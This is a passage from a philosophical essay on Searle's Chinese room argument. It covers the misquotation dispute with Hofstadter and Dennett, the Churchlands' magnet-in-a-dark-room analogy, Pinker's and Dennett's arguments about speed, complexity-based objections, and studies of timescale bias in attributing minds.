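They do have a good explanation of why the man would stay ignorant even if the system understood. One computer can imitate another so exactly that users can tell them apart only by their speed. Programmers call the imitated computer a virtual machine, and they normally seal it off from the real machine that runs it. The simulated woman and the man who simulates her are sealed off from each other in the same way.

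Hofstadter and Dennett contrast Searle's man with someone who really learns Chinese. They ask you to imagine teaching a class in China by forming each thought in English and using rules to convert it into mouth movements. They doubt that anyone could speak a language well this way. A good learner stops hearing the sounds and hears only the meanings, because the new language has mixed with her existing concepts and changed how her neurons fire. Memorising the rule book does none of this for Searle's man, so he would fail to understand Chinese whether or not he was running a mind that understood it.

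### The quarrel over "bits of paper"

In his article, Searle mocked the idea that a man who doesn't understand Chinese might, together with some "bits of paper", form a system that does. Hofstadter and Dennett misquoted the phrase as "a few slips of paper". They called the remark offhand and said it revealed how the image he had created had blinded him to the realities of the situation.

Searle's review, "The Myth of the Computer", appeared in The New York Review of Books on 29 April 1982. He accused the two editors of fabricating the quotation, repeating it five times and basing their argument on it. He wrote that it was the opposite of what he had said and called it "unique in my experience." In a footnote he added that, judging by the initials at the end of the commentary, Hofstadter had done it, not Dennett.

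Dennett replied in the issue of 24 June. He apologised for the misquotation, saying that he and Hofstadter had accidentally got the words wrong once and then quoted their own mistake four times. He said future printings would correct it, but nothing else in the commentary would need to change, "not so much as a word or comma".

Dennett thought Searle's actual wording was just as misleading, because a person plus some bits of paper doesn't sound very different from a person alone. He suggested thinking instead of a person plus the Library of Congress and all its staff, which might well have powers that none of its parts have. He also quoted a letter in which Searle said that all the bits of paper in the world would add nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had said they would. The claim was that the whole system has the power to understand,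 not that it gives the man this power.

Searle replied, below Dennett's letter in The New York Review of Books, that the misquotation did matter. Hofstadter and Dennett's version of the systems reply depends on the program being huge, and the false quotation made it look as though he hadn't noticed. But his own statement of the reply shows that the program would fill a very large number of bits of paper. He also said that size was irrelevant, because even a system as big as the Library of Congress would have no way to attach meaning to the symbols.

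Both sides were right about the wording. Searle's article gives the man a large ledger and banks of Chinese symbols, so he clearly didn't think the program was short. But Hofstadter and Dennett's argument works just as well with "bits of paper", because they objected to how small the phrase makes the rest of the system sound.

Dennett's library illustrates their method. It describes the same kind of system as Searle's bits of paper in words that make it sound bigger, and many readers will find it easier to believe that a library and its staff understand Chinese. That should make us less confident in our first reaction to the room, though it doesn't show that the library understands Chinese. Searle's rejoinder avoids this problem because it relies on his premise that syntax isn't enough for meaning, not on our reaction to the room. If that premise is true, no system can understand Chinese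 just by running the program, whatever its size or speed.

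## The Churchlands' dark room and Pinker's argument from slowness

In their 1990 exchange with Searle, Churchland and Churchland allowed that his premise that syntax isn't enough for meaning might be true, but said he couldn't claim to know it. AI researchers were betting that the right symbol processing, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce understanding. Searle's premise simply contradicts this, and Churchland and Churchland reckoned that it provided 90 percent of the support for his conclusion.

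To show how such a premise could seem obvious and still be false, they made up a matching argument about light.

### A magnet in a dark room

In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves, which a moving magnet can produce. Churchland and Churchland imagine a critic soon afterwards attacking this idea the way Searle attacks strong AI.

| Searle on programs | The critic on light |
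|---|---|
| Programs are formal (syntactic). | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Minds have contents (semantics). | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it. | Forces by themselves neither amount to luminance nor guarantee it. |
| So programs neither amount to minds nor guarantee them. | So electricity and magnetism neither amount to light nor guarantee it. |

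The critic supports the premise about forces with a thought experiment in which a man pumps a bar magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this sends out electromagnetic waves, so the magnet should shine, but the room stays pitch-black. The critic finds it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

We now know that the critic is wrong. Searle's premise may still be true, but the critic's mistake shows that a premise can seem obvious, and have a vivid example behind it, and still be false.

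Maxwell could object that the man is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of 10¹⁵. (The man at the valves is slower than a brain by a factor of about 10¹⁴.) One wave a second gives a wavelength of 300,000 km, most of the way to the Moon, while that of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre. But the critic can answer that frequency doesn't matter, because on Maxwell's own theory the room already contains everything essential to light. Maxwell could reply that the room is full of light, though of a kind too feeble for our eyes. Churchland and Churchland think he'd be right, and that everyone in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

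Supporters of strong AI are in much the same position. They can hardly disagree with Searle that speed is irrelevant and that a slow thinker is still a thinker, since they hold that running the right program, at any speed, is enough for a mind. So instead of objecting that the Chinese room is absurdly slow, they have to say that it does understand Chinese and that we fail to notice.

Churchland and Churchland don't say this themselves, because they think the room processes information in the wrong way. They advise Maxwell to reject the premise about forces, say that the dark room shows nothing about the nature of light, and call for more research into whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. They also give real examples of failures of imagination. The philosopher George Berkeley couldn't see how compression waves in air could be sound, and well into the twentieth century some people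 couldn't imagine how lifeless matter, however organised, could be alive.

### Pinker's argument

The Churchlands use the dark room mainly to argue that Searle exploits our ignorance of how understanding works. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the trouble with Searle's example is its slowness.

In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) defends the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is information processing. Like other functionalists, he thinks the same program could run on very different materials, but he accepts that the material affects how quickly and easily the program runs.

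In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Pinker starts with the man in the dark room, who makes waves too slow for us to see as light. We'd be wrong to conclude that fast waves can't be light either. Pinker argues that Searle has likewise slowed down mental computation until people no longer think of it as understanding, "since understanding is ordinarily much faster".

This is a debunking argument, and we can set it out in steps:

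1. People judge that a very slow system, such as the water pipes, doesn't understand Chinese.
2. They judge this because the system is slow. If the same process ran at the speed of a brain, they would judge differently.
3. Slowness isn't evidence that a system lacks understanding.
4. So their judgment gives us no reason to think that the slow system doesn't understand.

Other debunking arguments have the same form, with size or strangeness in place of slowness. They all undermine a reason for denying that something understands, without giving a reason to believe that it does.

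Step 2 is a psychological claim that experiments can test. It's less plausible for the man in Searle's room than for the pipes. If he followed his rules a million times faster, he still couldn't say which symbol means "hamburger", so his slowness isn't the only reason we think he's ignorant. The argument that the water pipes don't understand depends more on readers' judgment about the whole system, so the debunking argument weakens it more.

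Searle can't easily reject step 3, given his own view that speed is irrelevant. But slowness can sometimes be indirect evidence that a program is doing a task in the wrong way. Churchland and Churchland drew this conclusion about programs of the late 1970s and early 1980s that took far longer than a real visual system to recognise objects, although signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. The retina sends the brain almost a million signals at once, and the brain processes them together.

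So when a machine with fast parts is slow, we have some reason to think it isn't organised like a brain. We can't conclude this about the water pipes, because their slowness comes from having a single operator or, without him, mostly from their size.

Pinker's comparison can also support two conclusions. One is that the slow system understands Chinese and we fail to notice. The other is that the slow system doesn't understand Chinese, but we can't infer anything from this about a fast one. The second fits Pinker's wording about light quite well, since the mistake he describes is about rapid waves. But it's a bad option for a supporter of strong AI, who would have to accept that the right program isn't enough for understanding unless it also runs quickly.

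According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pinker also thinks Searle is only exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people hesitate to use outside stereotypical conditions. This claim is hard to reconcile with the debunking argument. If ordinary speed is one of those conditions, people who won't say that the water pipes understand are using the word correctly, so there is no mistake to debunk. Pinker would need to add that something important goes on whether the process is fast or slow, whatever we call it.

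### Searle's answer

Searle replied to the dark room in his own article for the same issue of *Scientific American*. He called the comparison with light amusing but thought the two cases weren't alike. Physicists explain light by its causes, "right down to the ground." He repeated his 1980 claim that formal symbols have no causal powers beyond bringing about a program's next step, and wrote that we already know everything relevant about 0s and 1s. On his view, then, it makes no sense to wait for more research on symbols, as it did with light.

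Searle added that he hadn't argued much for his premise about syntax because he considered it a logical truth. If some undetectable Chinese thinking really is going on in the room, he asks, what could make it Chinese? The man might get bored and decide that the symbols stand for chess moves, and someone looking in through the window might read them as stock market predictions. He concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own, since they would fit any of these readings.

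He then gave Churchland and Churchland a choice between two ways of understanding "syntax":

- It could mean abstract symbols. These have no physical powers at all, so they aren't comparable to electromagnetic waves.
- It could mean the physical workings of the machine that runs the program. These are comparable to electromagnetic waves, but this doesn't help strong AI, which treats the physical details as irrelevant.

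Searle's own computers gave off heat and a humming noise. He saw no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness too, though he thought the idea was scientifically out of the question. If one did, the hardware would be responsible, not the program.

This choice again leaves out causal organisation, which is physical but can be the same in different materials. Similarly, a candle, a firefly and the Sun are made of very different things, but they all give off light because of what their charged particles do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about a kitchen toaster. If a light square of bread counts as 0 and a dark one as 1, the toaster turns 0s into 1s, and nobody is puzzled that this "syntax" produces toast.

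A different problem with Searle's chess example is that it applies to brains too. You could decide that the firings in a Chinese speaker's brain stand for chess moves, and she would go on thinking about hamburgers. So outsiders' ability to reinterpret a process doesn't show that it has no meaning of its own. Searle would say that her thoughts get their meaning from her biology, but then his argument depends on that claim, and the chess example adds nothing.

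Pinker agrees with Searle that you can give "any heap of stuff" a contrived interpretation afterwards. He thinks a symbol carries information because it is regularly connected with something in the world, and that it also causes other things to happen. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age even if nobody counts them. On this account, the Chinese room seems a poor candidate for understanding, because nothing in it has ever been in contact with the hamburgers its symbols are supposed to refer to. Water pipes that copied a particular speaker's brain might do better if they were connected to a body.

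Searle's answer about symbols doesn't apply to the self-acting water system anyway, because its water and valves have physical effects, as a magnet does. He would have to argue that they're the wrong effects. Churchland and Churchland ask which of the brain's causal powers an artificial mind would need. An artificial mind needn't be able to smell bad when it rots, as a brain can, just as an artificial flying device needn't lay eggs. Searle presumably means only the powers that matter for thinking, but research has to determine which ones those are.

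### How far the comparison with light goes

If the Churchlands' room would look dark whether or not Maxwell was right, its darkness isn't evidence against him. Similarly, if readers would find the water pipes lifeless whether or not the pipes understood Chinese, that reaction isn't much evidence that the pipes don't understand it.

But we know the critic is wrong only because physicists had other ways to find out what light is. Maxwell calculated how fast electromagnetic waves should travel, and the answer closely matched the measured speed of light. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the laboratory and showed that they reflect and bend as light does. Anyone who doubted that slowly oscillating waves and light were the same kind of thing could use instruments to trace the whole range between them.

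Nobody has a theory of this kind for understanding, or an instrument that detects it. Churchland and Churchland themselves say that how the brain manages meaning "is still unknown". They also chose an example in which the doubter turned out to be wrong, and it's easy to invent one in which he's right. An alchemist might claim that stirring molten lead turns it into gold, but too slowly for anyone to notice. He could also complain that his critics relied on what they could see, but he'd still be wrong.

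Light also provides an argument that speed matters. A magnet pumped once a second doesn't give off visible light, and not just because of the limits of our eyes. Light delivers its energy in packets whose energy is proportional to the light's frequency. A packet of green light carries enough energy to change a pigment molecule in the eye or to help a leaf make sugar. A packet from the slow magnet carries about 500 trillion times less energy, and making the waves stronger only produces more of these tiny packets. So the slow waves lack powers that the fast ones have. If understanding is like visible light, slow computation might lack it in the same way.

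Whether this is a good comparison depends on what we take understanding to be like. "Electromagnetic wave" covers every frequency, while "visible light" covers a range in which the highest frequency is only about twice the lowest. Green light at half its frequency would be infrared, which we can't see. But a Chinese speaker whose whole brain ran at half speed would apparently still understand the story about the hamburger. So if there is a minimum speed for understanding, the cut-off isn't nearly so close to normal. That leaves open whether there's a limit much further down, at a slow-down factor of a few hundred or of 10¹⁴. (Daniel Dennett argues that speed does matter, at least for intelligence.)

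### Aliens who don't believe in meat

Pinker ends his discussion of Searle with a science fiction story about aliens who can't believe that humans think. It matches "They're Made Out of Meat", which Bisson (1991) published in the magazine *Omni*. The story is a conversation between two alien explorers. One reports that they have taken several humans aboard their ship, probed them all the way through, and found only meat. The other says this is impossible and asks about the radio signals humans have sent to the stars. The first explains that machines send them, but the other still can't accept that meat could think.

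The aliens have good evidence that humans think, but they reject it once they learn what is inside us. This is close to what Searle recommended for the robot with a computer in its skull, which we'd stop crediting with a mind once we learned how it worked. But the story is funny because readers already know that meat can think, and we don't know that about water pipes. The aliens' mistake is also about material rather than speed, so the story gives us a reason to be careful with our intuitions about minds but doesn't support Pinker's claim about slowness in particular.

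The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several other complaints about intuition. In his 1980 commentary on Searle, Ned Block wrote that Searle's argument gets its force from intuitions that certain things don't think. He added that other considerations can outweigh intuitions, and that we may need to change our concept of understanding to fit what we discover. The philosopher Margaret Boden likewise thought that scientific progress could change our intuitions about how minds depend on matter. Jerome Wakefield, following Block, argued that we should judge a scientific theory of meaning by how much it explains, even if it conflicts with our ordinary ideas. (Wakefield has other objections to computational theories of meaning.)

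This seems right about theories that already explain a lot. People gave up the intuition that the Earth stands still because the alternative explained so much, and a successful theory of understanding might change our minds about the pipes in the same way. But no theory of understanding has had that kind of success yet, so Block's point doesn't give us a reason to overrule our intuition about the pipes now.

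The philosopher Larry Hauser went further and questioned Searle's report of his own ignorance. Hauser argued that Searle may find it obvious that he understands no Chinese, but this doesn't prove it. This objection is weaker, because we don't need to take Searle's word for it. We could ask him in English what the symbols mean, and he would have no idea. Some part of the system might understand them, but arguing that would repeat the systems reply.

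The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. The woman with a tiny operator in her head seems to be the counterpart to the water pipes, since her case persuades many readers that a system can understand what its operator doesn't. If Thagard is right, we shouldn't expect another thought experiment to settle the matter.

### Correcting for slowness

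The obvious way to correct for slowness is to turn up Hofstadter and Dennett's speed knob and judge the pipes again. This is a useful test of step 2 of the debunking argument, as long as nothing else in the description changes. But if your judgment changes, the new one may also be biased, because people may be too ready to see a mind in anything that answers promptly.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing designed his test to remove bias by concealing what the machine was made of. We could also conceal its speed by giving judges a transcript of the questions and answers without any times. A water brain that worked perfectly would then do as well as the speaker it copied. But the judges would have only the answers to go by, and Searle's original question was whether the right answers are enough for understanding.

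A better method would be to find out how often slowness misleads us in cases where we already know the answer. Suppose that researchers show people recordings of Chinese speakers, who understand what they're saying, and of machines that just play back stored sentences. They show each recording at normal speed and again at a tiny fraction of it, and ask whether the speaker or machine understands. Here are some invented results:

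| Speed | Say that the speaker doesn't understand | Say that the machine doesn't understand | How much more often they say it of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 80% | 16 times |
| Very slow | 80% | 95% | about 1.2 times |

The last column is the number by which a judgment of "it doesn't understand" should multiply the odds that the thing doesn't understand. If you began by thinking the chances were even, such a judgment should make you 94% confident at normal speed, but only 54% confident at the slow speed. With results like these, we'd have measured how little evidence a judgment about something slow gives us, without assuming anything about water pipes.

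Everything we know to understand Chinese has a human brain, so the results would measure only how well people recognise understanding in a slowed-down human. People might be better or worse at recognising it in a system of water pipes.

Large language models already answer questions in seconds, so no correction for slowness is needed, and people still disagree about whether they understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who thinks that chatbots understand some of what they say in roughly the way that people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions but without grasping why the equations are as they are. The disagreement shows that people can doubt a fast machine's understanding. But these programs don't simulate anyone's neurons, so we can't infer from this what people would think of a fast water brain.

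Researchers can also build parts of a brain from other materials and run them at normal speed. Churchland and Churchland describe chips that Carver Mead's team at the California Institute of Technology modeled on a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea, the part of the inner ear that detects sound. The chips respond to real light and sound in real time, without neurochemicals, and their output is very similar to that of the real organs. Churchland and Churchland don't claim that the artificial retina sees anything, because it has no brain to send signals to. If engineers could copy the rest of the brain in this way, the resulting machine would be neither slow nor large and would have no operator. Searle could still ask whether it understood anything, but critics could no longer blame its speed.

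## Dennett's argument that intelligence needs speed

Pinker thinks that slowness misleads people who judge Searle's example. Dennett (1987) argues in *Fast Thinking* that slowness can also limit the system itself, because a machine that runs the right program too slowly lacks an ability that minds have. He thinks a supporter of strong AI can admit this without conceding anything to Searle. He also bet that only living brains would prove fast enough.

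### Two claims about computers

Dennett begins by separating two propositions that sound alike. In paraphrase:

- (S) No computer program could by itself produce mental states that are about something, as a human brain does.
- (D) Nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control the quick, intelligent behaviour of a normal person, as a human brain does.

S is Searle's claim about programs as such, however fast they run. (Dennett sets aside the trivial reading, on which a program that isn't running can't even add two and two.) D is a claim about hardware. The right program might exist, and running it fast enough might be sufficient for a mind, even if no digital computer could run it that fast.

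Dennett thought S was incoherent. He considered D a sensible empirical claim with some merit, though he wasn't convinced it was true. A good enough computer would refute D but wouldn't count against S, because Searle accepts that a machine could match human behaviour perfectly and still have no mind.

### Ways of running out of time

The case for D starts with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel about intelligent beings who live in a plane. A sceptic had objected that such beings couldn't be intelligent, because a brain needs many connections, and in two dimensions you can't wire even five things to one another without wires crossing. Dennett answers that signals can take turns at a crossing, as cars do at traffic lights. The mathematician John von Neumann had proved that a two-dimensional machine can compute anything that any other computer can. But waiting at crossings would slow a flat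 creature's thinking, and in our world it would be too slow to look after itself.

Doing one thing at a time similarly slowed most computers in 1987. Such serial machines, of which Searle's man at the valves is an extreme case, can in principle compute whatever parallel ones can. But Dennett thought they would take unreasonably long over tasks like recognising patterns and searching memory, even with microscopic parts and signals moving at the speed of light. The brain has millions of channels working at once, and he concluded that only a massively parallel machine was likely to control human behaviour.

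None of this requires living tissue. Signals travel much faster in electronics than in nerves, so a parallel electronic machine might easily be faster than the brain. Finally, Dennett speculates that each neuron may itself be a tiny computer, which uses enzymes and other molecules to work out when to fire. Even a small, fast chip simulating the neuron might not keep up, because the molecules are smaller and faster.

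Dennett took this idea from the biologist Jacques Monod and called it "not very likely, but hardly disproved". The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him it couldn't work because a change in one molecule has to spread and grow by slow diffusion before it can affect a neuron's firing. That delay would cancel out the time saved by using a single molecule. Other neuroscientists were less sure but couldn't suggest a faster route. Dennett admitted that this part of his argument was probably hopeless.

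If it were correct, though, a program could be right in every detail but too slow to be useful. Dennett compares such a program to missile-defence software that runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile. This would defeat AI researchers who wanted to build a robot, but those who only wanted a theory of intelligence could accept it, as meteorologists can understand the weather without being able to simulate it in time for a forecast.

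### One program at two speeds

In Dennett's central case, two machines run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. He suggests imagining the slow one as beer cans tied together with string, in honour of Searle's favourite example. Both compute the same function, but if the fast machine takes a second to brake for a child in the road, the slow one takes eleven and a half days. The fast machine therefore has a causal power that the slow one lacks, the power to guide a moving body through the world. Dennett says we may for this reason call the fast machine "literally a mind" and not the slow one.

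Dennett's argument differs from Pinker's view that slowness misleads us. If someone speeds up the water pipes and then changes her mind about them, Pinker would say she has corrected a mistake. For Dennett, the pipes may have changed too, and her first judgment may have been right about the slow version. He would reject the debunking argument's claim that slowness isn't evidence against understanding, at least if "understanding" means having a mind in his sense.

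His view also requires strong AI to claim less, since two machines can run the same program while only the fast one has a mind. Dennett says strong AI is committed only to the claim that the right program gives a machine a mind, whatever the machine is made of, provided that it runs fast enough to deal with a body's senses and muscles. This differs from the claim Searle attacked and is easier to defend. Dennett also considers including speed in the definition of "the right program". Strong AI could then keep its original wording, but a program would no longer be purely formal, and Searle could reasonably say that this was his point.

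### Slow worlds and patient correspondents

Dennett thinks a machine's speed matters relative to its surroundings, and that nothing mysterious happens when it passes some critical speed. In a universe where the important events happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down a hundredfold without losing any intelligence. If we could slow the world around the beer cans by a factor of a million, they would do as well as their twin.

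By Dennett's standard, even Searle's man and his water pipes could be intelligent about something that changes slowly enough, such as the positions of continents. If the man takes three million years to reproduce each second of brain activity, an ocean 5,000 km wide could close in about half a minute of the system's own time, and the Sun would become a red giant in less than half an hour. The system would be quick enough to keep track of drifting continents if that were its only task, but far too slow to deal with traffic.

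That isn't absurd in itself, since whether a key opens a door depends on the door as well as the key. The philosopher Peter Suber finds this view attractive at first because it makes intelligence less mysterious. But in *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989), he objects that an organism can cope with its surroundings only if something like intelligence already arises from its neurons. Two systems can have the same internal workings and differ in how well they cope, so it's natural to ask whether we meant the workings or the coping by "mind".

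If everything around a Chinese speaker sped up a million times while she stayed the same, a whole day would pass for her in less than a tenth of a second. She couldn't cross a road or make out a word anyone said, and by Dennett's standard she would be as badly off as the beer cans. But nothing in her head would have changed. If she had been thinking about the story of the burned hamburger, she would still know that the man didn't eat it.

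An immortal correspondent could send the man at the valves a question about the hamburger, wait six million years, and get a sensible answer. The delay would do no harm, because the question wouldn't change while she waited and nothing would depend on a quick reply. Dennett should probably call the system intelligent in its dealings with her, since her patience makes her part of an environment that doesn't require speed. But then slowness is no obstacle in Searle's original example either, because the people outside the room only pass in questions and wait. A water brain whose valves worked automatically could answer letters within minutes, though it would be too slow to steer a body across a street.

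In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), Kristina Šekrst and Sandro Skansi draw a different conclusion about the waiting. They follow the computer scientist Ian Parberry in objecting that Searle treats computation as if it required no resources. If the room answered much too slowly or too quickly, they say, nobody outside would take it for a Chinese speaker, and the argument would be pointless. This is a good objection to anyone who uses the room to attack a test of behaviour. But strong AI in its original form implies that the room understands Chinese at any speed, whether or not it fools anyone.

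### What the slow machine lacks

Dennett says a slow creature isn't "practically intelligent", and his argument for that seems right. A creature that takes eleven days to notice a falling rock isn't intelligent in any way that helps it. But he extends this argument to having a mind, and practical intelligence is only part of what people mean by that.

Dennett mentions patients with Parkinson's disease whose brains, some people had suggested, might be normal except that they were terribly slowed down. He says the condition is no less crippling if so. That's true, but if slowness is the whole trouble, a patient who eventually gives the right answer has presumably understood the question.

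The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected Dennett's view in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that even extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that Searle's claim is about understanding, not quick wits. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

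Speed does seem to affect understanding in some cases, but only because the parts of a process have to keep pace with one another. Suber points out that someone who read a book at one word a year would miss the point of it. He attributes this to a mismatch between the reading and a brain used to a faster pace; a brain that ran slowly enough might take in one word a year just as we take in several a second. The slow twin has no such mismatch, since its parts keep pace with one another.

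Dennett's own theory of meaning doesn't require speed either. He thinks all intentionality is derived, including ours, so there is no original kind for a machine to lack. A shopping list has derived intentionality even while it sits in a pocket, and it's hard to see why the slow machine's states should lose theirs because they change slowly. Dennett could accept that these states are about hamburgers and deny only that the machine can do much with them, which would make speed a condition for intelligence but not for meaning. He says that "Fast Thinking" isn't the place to discuss consciousness at length.

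### Searle says behaviour is beside the point

Searle replied, much as he had in 1982, that the power to control behaviour is irrelevant. Dennett quotes him as distinguishing the brain's power to produce mental states from its power to turn inputs into outputs. A robot with the second power might function perfectly well in the world and still be "a total zombie", with no inner experience. On this view, neither of Dennett's twins gets a mind from its program, and speed only makes the fast one more useful.

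Dennett repeated his complaint that the causal powers Searle attributes to brains have no detectable effects. He added that, for all Searle could show, left-handed people's brains might only mimic the ones that produce real mental states. This example isn't very troubling, because left-handers' brains work on the same biology as everyone else's, and it's reasonable to expect similar causes to have similar effects. The complaint has more force for silicon and water, where the causes differ.

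The two men argued about the chapter again in The New York Review of Books in 1995. Dennett complained that Searle had always called its points irrelevant without arguing that they were. Searle said he had just reread it and found two mistakes. The first was that Dennett assumed that whatever behaves as if it had mental states must have them, which is what the Chinese room challenges. The second was that Dennett presented the argument as being about consciousness, when Searle's claim was that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously.

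The first complaint has some force, although Dennett had answered it in advance by saying that he counts everything observable as behaviour, including what goes on inside the body, as a biologist does when studying the gut. His view is therefore less crude than Searle suggests. But he counts the fast machine as a mind because it guides a body, and someone who doesn't already think that minds are for guiding bodies has little reason to agree.

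Searle's second complaint is weaker. He had come to hold that original intentionality requires consciousness, so he can't keep consciousness out of an argument about whether the room understands anything. Dennett seems right that many of Searle's readers are really relying on their intuitions about consciousness, but this doesn't show that the fast machine is conscious or that the slow one isn't.

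### Dennett's bet

Dennett said that if he ever saw something move through the world as quick-wittedly as C-3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*, he would bet a considerable sum that a living brain was controlling it, either on the spot or from a distance. His confidence in this bet goes beyond his argument for it, since he thought the step about molecules was unlikely to work.

Dennett relied on a single estimate, by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. The cost of computing had fallen tenfold five times in the previous 35 years. If that continued, an affordable machine with the brain's speed would arrive in about 2022. Sejnowski doubted that existing electronic technology could reach that speed and thought optical computing might be needed.

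Electronic computers reached this speed almost on schedule. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer performed 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, and Fugaku performed 415 times as many in June 2020, according to Šekrst and Skansi. In 2022 Nvidia released the H100, a single chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision AI programs use. By 2025 the largest data centres had over 100,000 chips of this class.

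This isn't enough to refute D, because Dennett allowed that Sejnowski's figure might be much too low if neurons compute with their molecules. If the detailed mouse simulation on Fugaku were scaled up to the number of neurons in a human brain and run in real time, it would need around 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, two million times Sejnowski's estimate. That is far beyond any single supercomputer, so Dennett may still be right about machines that copy the brain in detail.

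But D covers any program, and the programs that now hold conversations don't copy a brain. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o answered speech in about a third of a second on average, not much longer than the typical pause in human conversation. Live spoken conversation with such programs is common in 2026. Whether or not they understand what they say, these programs produce one kind of quick, intelligent human activity on digital computers.

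Dennett had described the gamble that made this possible, in which AI researchers leave out nearly all the detail of the real thing and hope that the behaviour doesn't depend on it. A designer might, for instance, replace a whole visual system with a stand-in that can give only 256 different reports on the surroundings. Dennett thought this might or might not work. Leaving out the neurons has worked very well for conversation.

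Controlling a body is harder to assess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Thagard held as early as 2013 that self-driving cars had refuted the Chinese room argument. Searle would have replied that driving isn't understanding, but the cars are relevant to D because they have to react to traffic in real time, which the beer cans couldn't do. In 2025 Waymo's taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

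Household robots have been closer to what Dennett expected. When the company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it said a human could remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. Dennett's bet included brains that control things from a distance, so he would have won on those chores.

D is about the whole range of what a normal person does, so a computer that talks fast and another that drives a taxi don't refute it. But Dennett's remark that it would be foolish to bet against D is no longer good advice. His reasons for taking D seriously were all about speed, and computers have turned out to be fast enough for some of the activities he had in mind. If a computer does one day control a robot like C-3PO, D will be false, but by Dennett's own standard the machine will have a mind. By Searle's standard, the robot's behavior would not settle whether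 the machine has one.

### Cost as well as speed

Dennett's twins take the same number of steps and differ only in how long each step takes. Complexity theorists are more interested in how the number of steps, or the amount of memory, grows as a task gets longer. With polynomial growth, a conversation twice as long might need two or four times as many steps or as much memory. With exponential growth, each extra sentence multiplies the requirement, which soon becomes impossible to meet.

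Ned Block's imaginary machine shows why this might matter for understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines programmers who store every sensible conversation of a certain length, so that the machine only has to find the conversation so far and read off the next line. An hour of conversation might contain 100 sentences of 20 words. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of that length (a figure Block calls utterly arbitrary), the machine has to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. If the conversations were sorted, it could find the right one in about 5,000 comparisons. Each answer would therefore take few steps, but hardly anyone would say that the machine understood the conversation. Block used it to argue that intelligence depends on what happens inside a system as well as on what the system says.

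In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) reports that many critics have said Searle's Chinese room tempts us to imagine a program as simple as a giant table of answers. The critics agree that such a table wouldn't understand anything, but say nobody could ever build one. They argue that a program compact enough to exist would have to work out its answers, and that to explain how it does this, we'd have to suppose that it represents concepts, learns and reasons. If the critics are right, two systems could give identical answers and only the efficient one would understand, because it was efficient. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to take a position on it.

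Block had already considered adding such a condition to a behavioural test of intelligence, and had three objections:

- It gives up on judging by behaviour alone, since it looks at how the system produces its answers.
- Human brains may not avoid exponential growth either. Perhaps they only put it off for long enough to get through a normal conversation, and a cleverly compressed version of his machine might do the same.
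- It is ad hoc, and someone may always think of another unintelligent machine that passes.

The first is a problem only for behaviourists, because functionalists already care about what goes on inside. Others deny that the giant table threatens behavioural tests at all. In the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber presents a paper arguing that no machine could pass the Turing test by memorising its answers. Block replies to such arguments that the machine only needs to be logically possible, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could build it.

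The man at the valves is extremely slow, but doubling the length of a conversation only doubles the time he needs, and it requires no more pipes. Aaronson counts a program as efficient if a system of about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses could plausibly carry it out, and the pipes copy a system of that size. On the critics' view, the pipes therefore belong with the compact program and not with the giant table, however long each answer takes. Dennett's standard gives the opposite result, because the pipes are too slow to keep up with the world.

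Even an efficient machine may not be intelligent. Šekrst and Skansi point out that a computer can multiply ten-digit numbers quickly without being conscious. Block describes another unintelligent machine that passes the test by calculating the path of every particle in your body to predict what you will type. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it may avoid exponential growth, but Block thinks it would only be calculating paths while you did the thinking. He says much the same about a machine that simulates your neurons, which is what Searle's man does with his pipes.

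## Experiments on speed, size and the attribution of minds

Pinker's debunking argument about the water pipes depends on the claim that people deny understanding to the pipes because they are slow. Psychologists have tested a similar claim about things people can watch moving. They found that animals, robots and pedestrians seem to have less of a mind when they move more slowly than people normally do. But things that move much faster than people also seem to have less of a mind, which Pinker's argument doesn't predict.

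Daniel Dennett suggested this pattern in his 1996 book *Kinds of Minds*. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner tested it in four studies in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007) and named it timescale bias.

### Sloths, robots and a purple blob

In the first study, 240 people rated 22 familiar things, including wolves, houseflies, sloths, vines, rocks and human beings. Each person rated ten or eleven of them by marking two lines, one for how fast the thing moves and one for how much it appears to have a mind. The further a thing's speed rating was from the same person's speed rating for humans, the less mind that person tended to see in it. The average correlations in the three groups of participants were -0.50, -0.44 and -0.63, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

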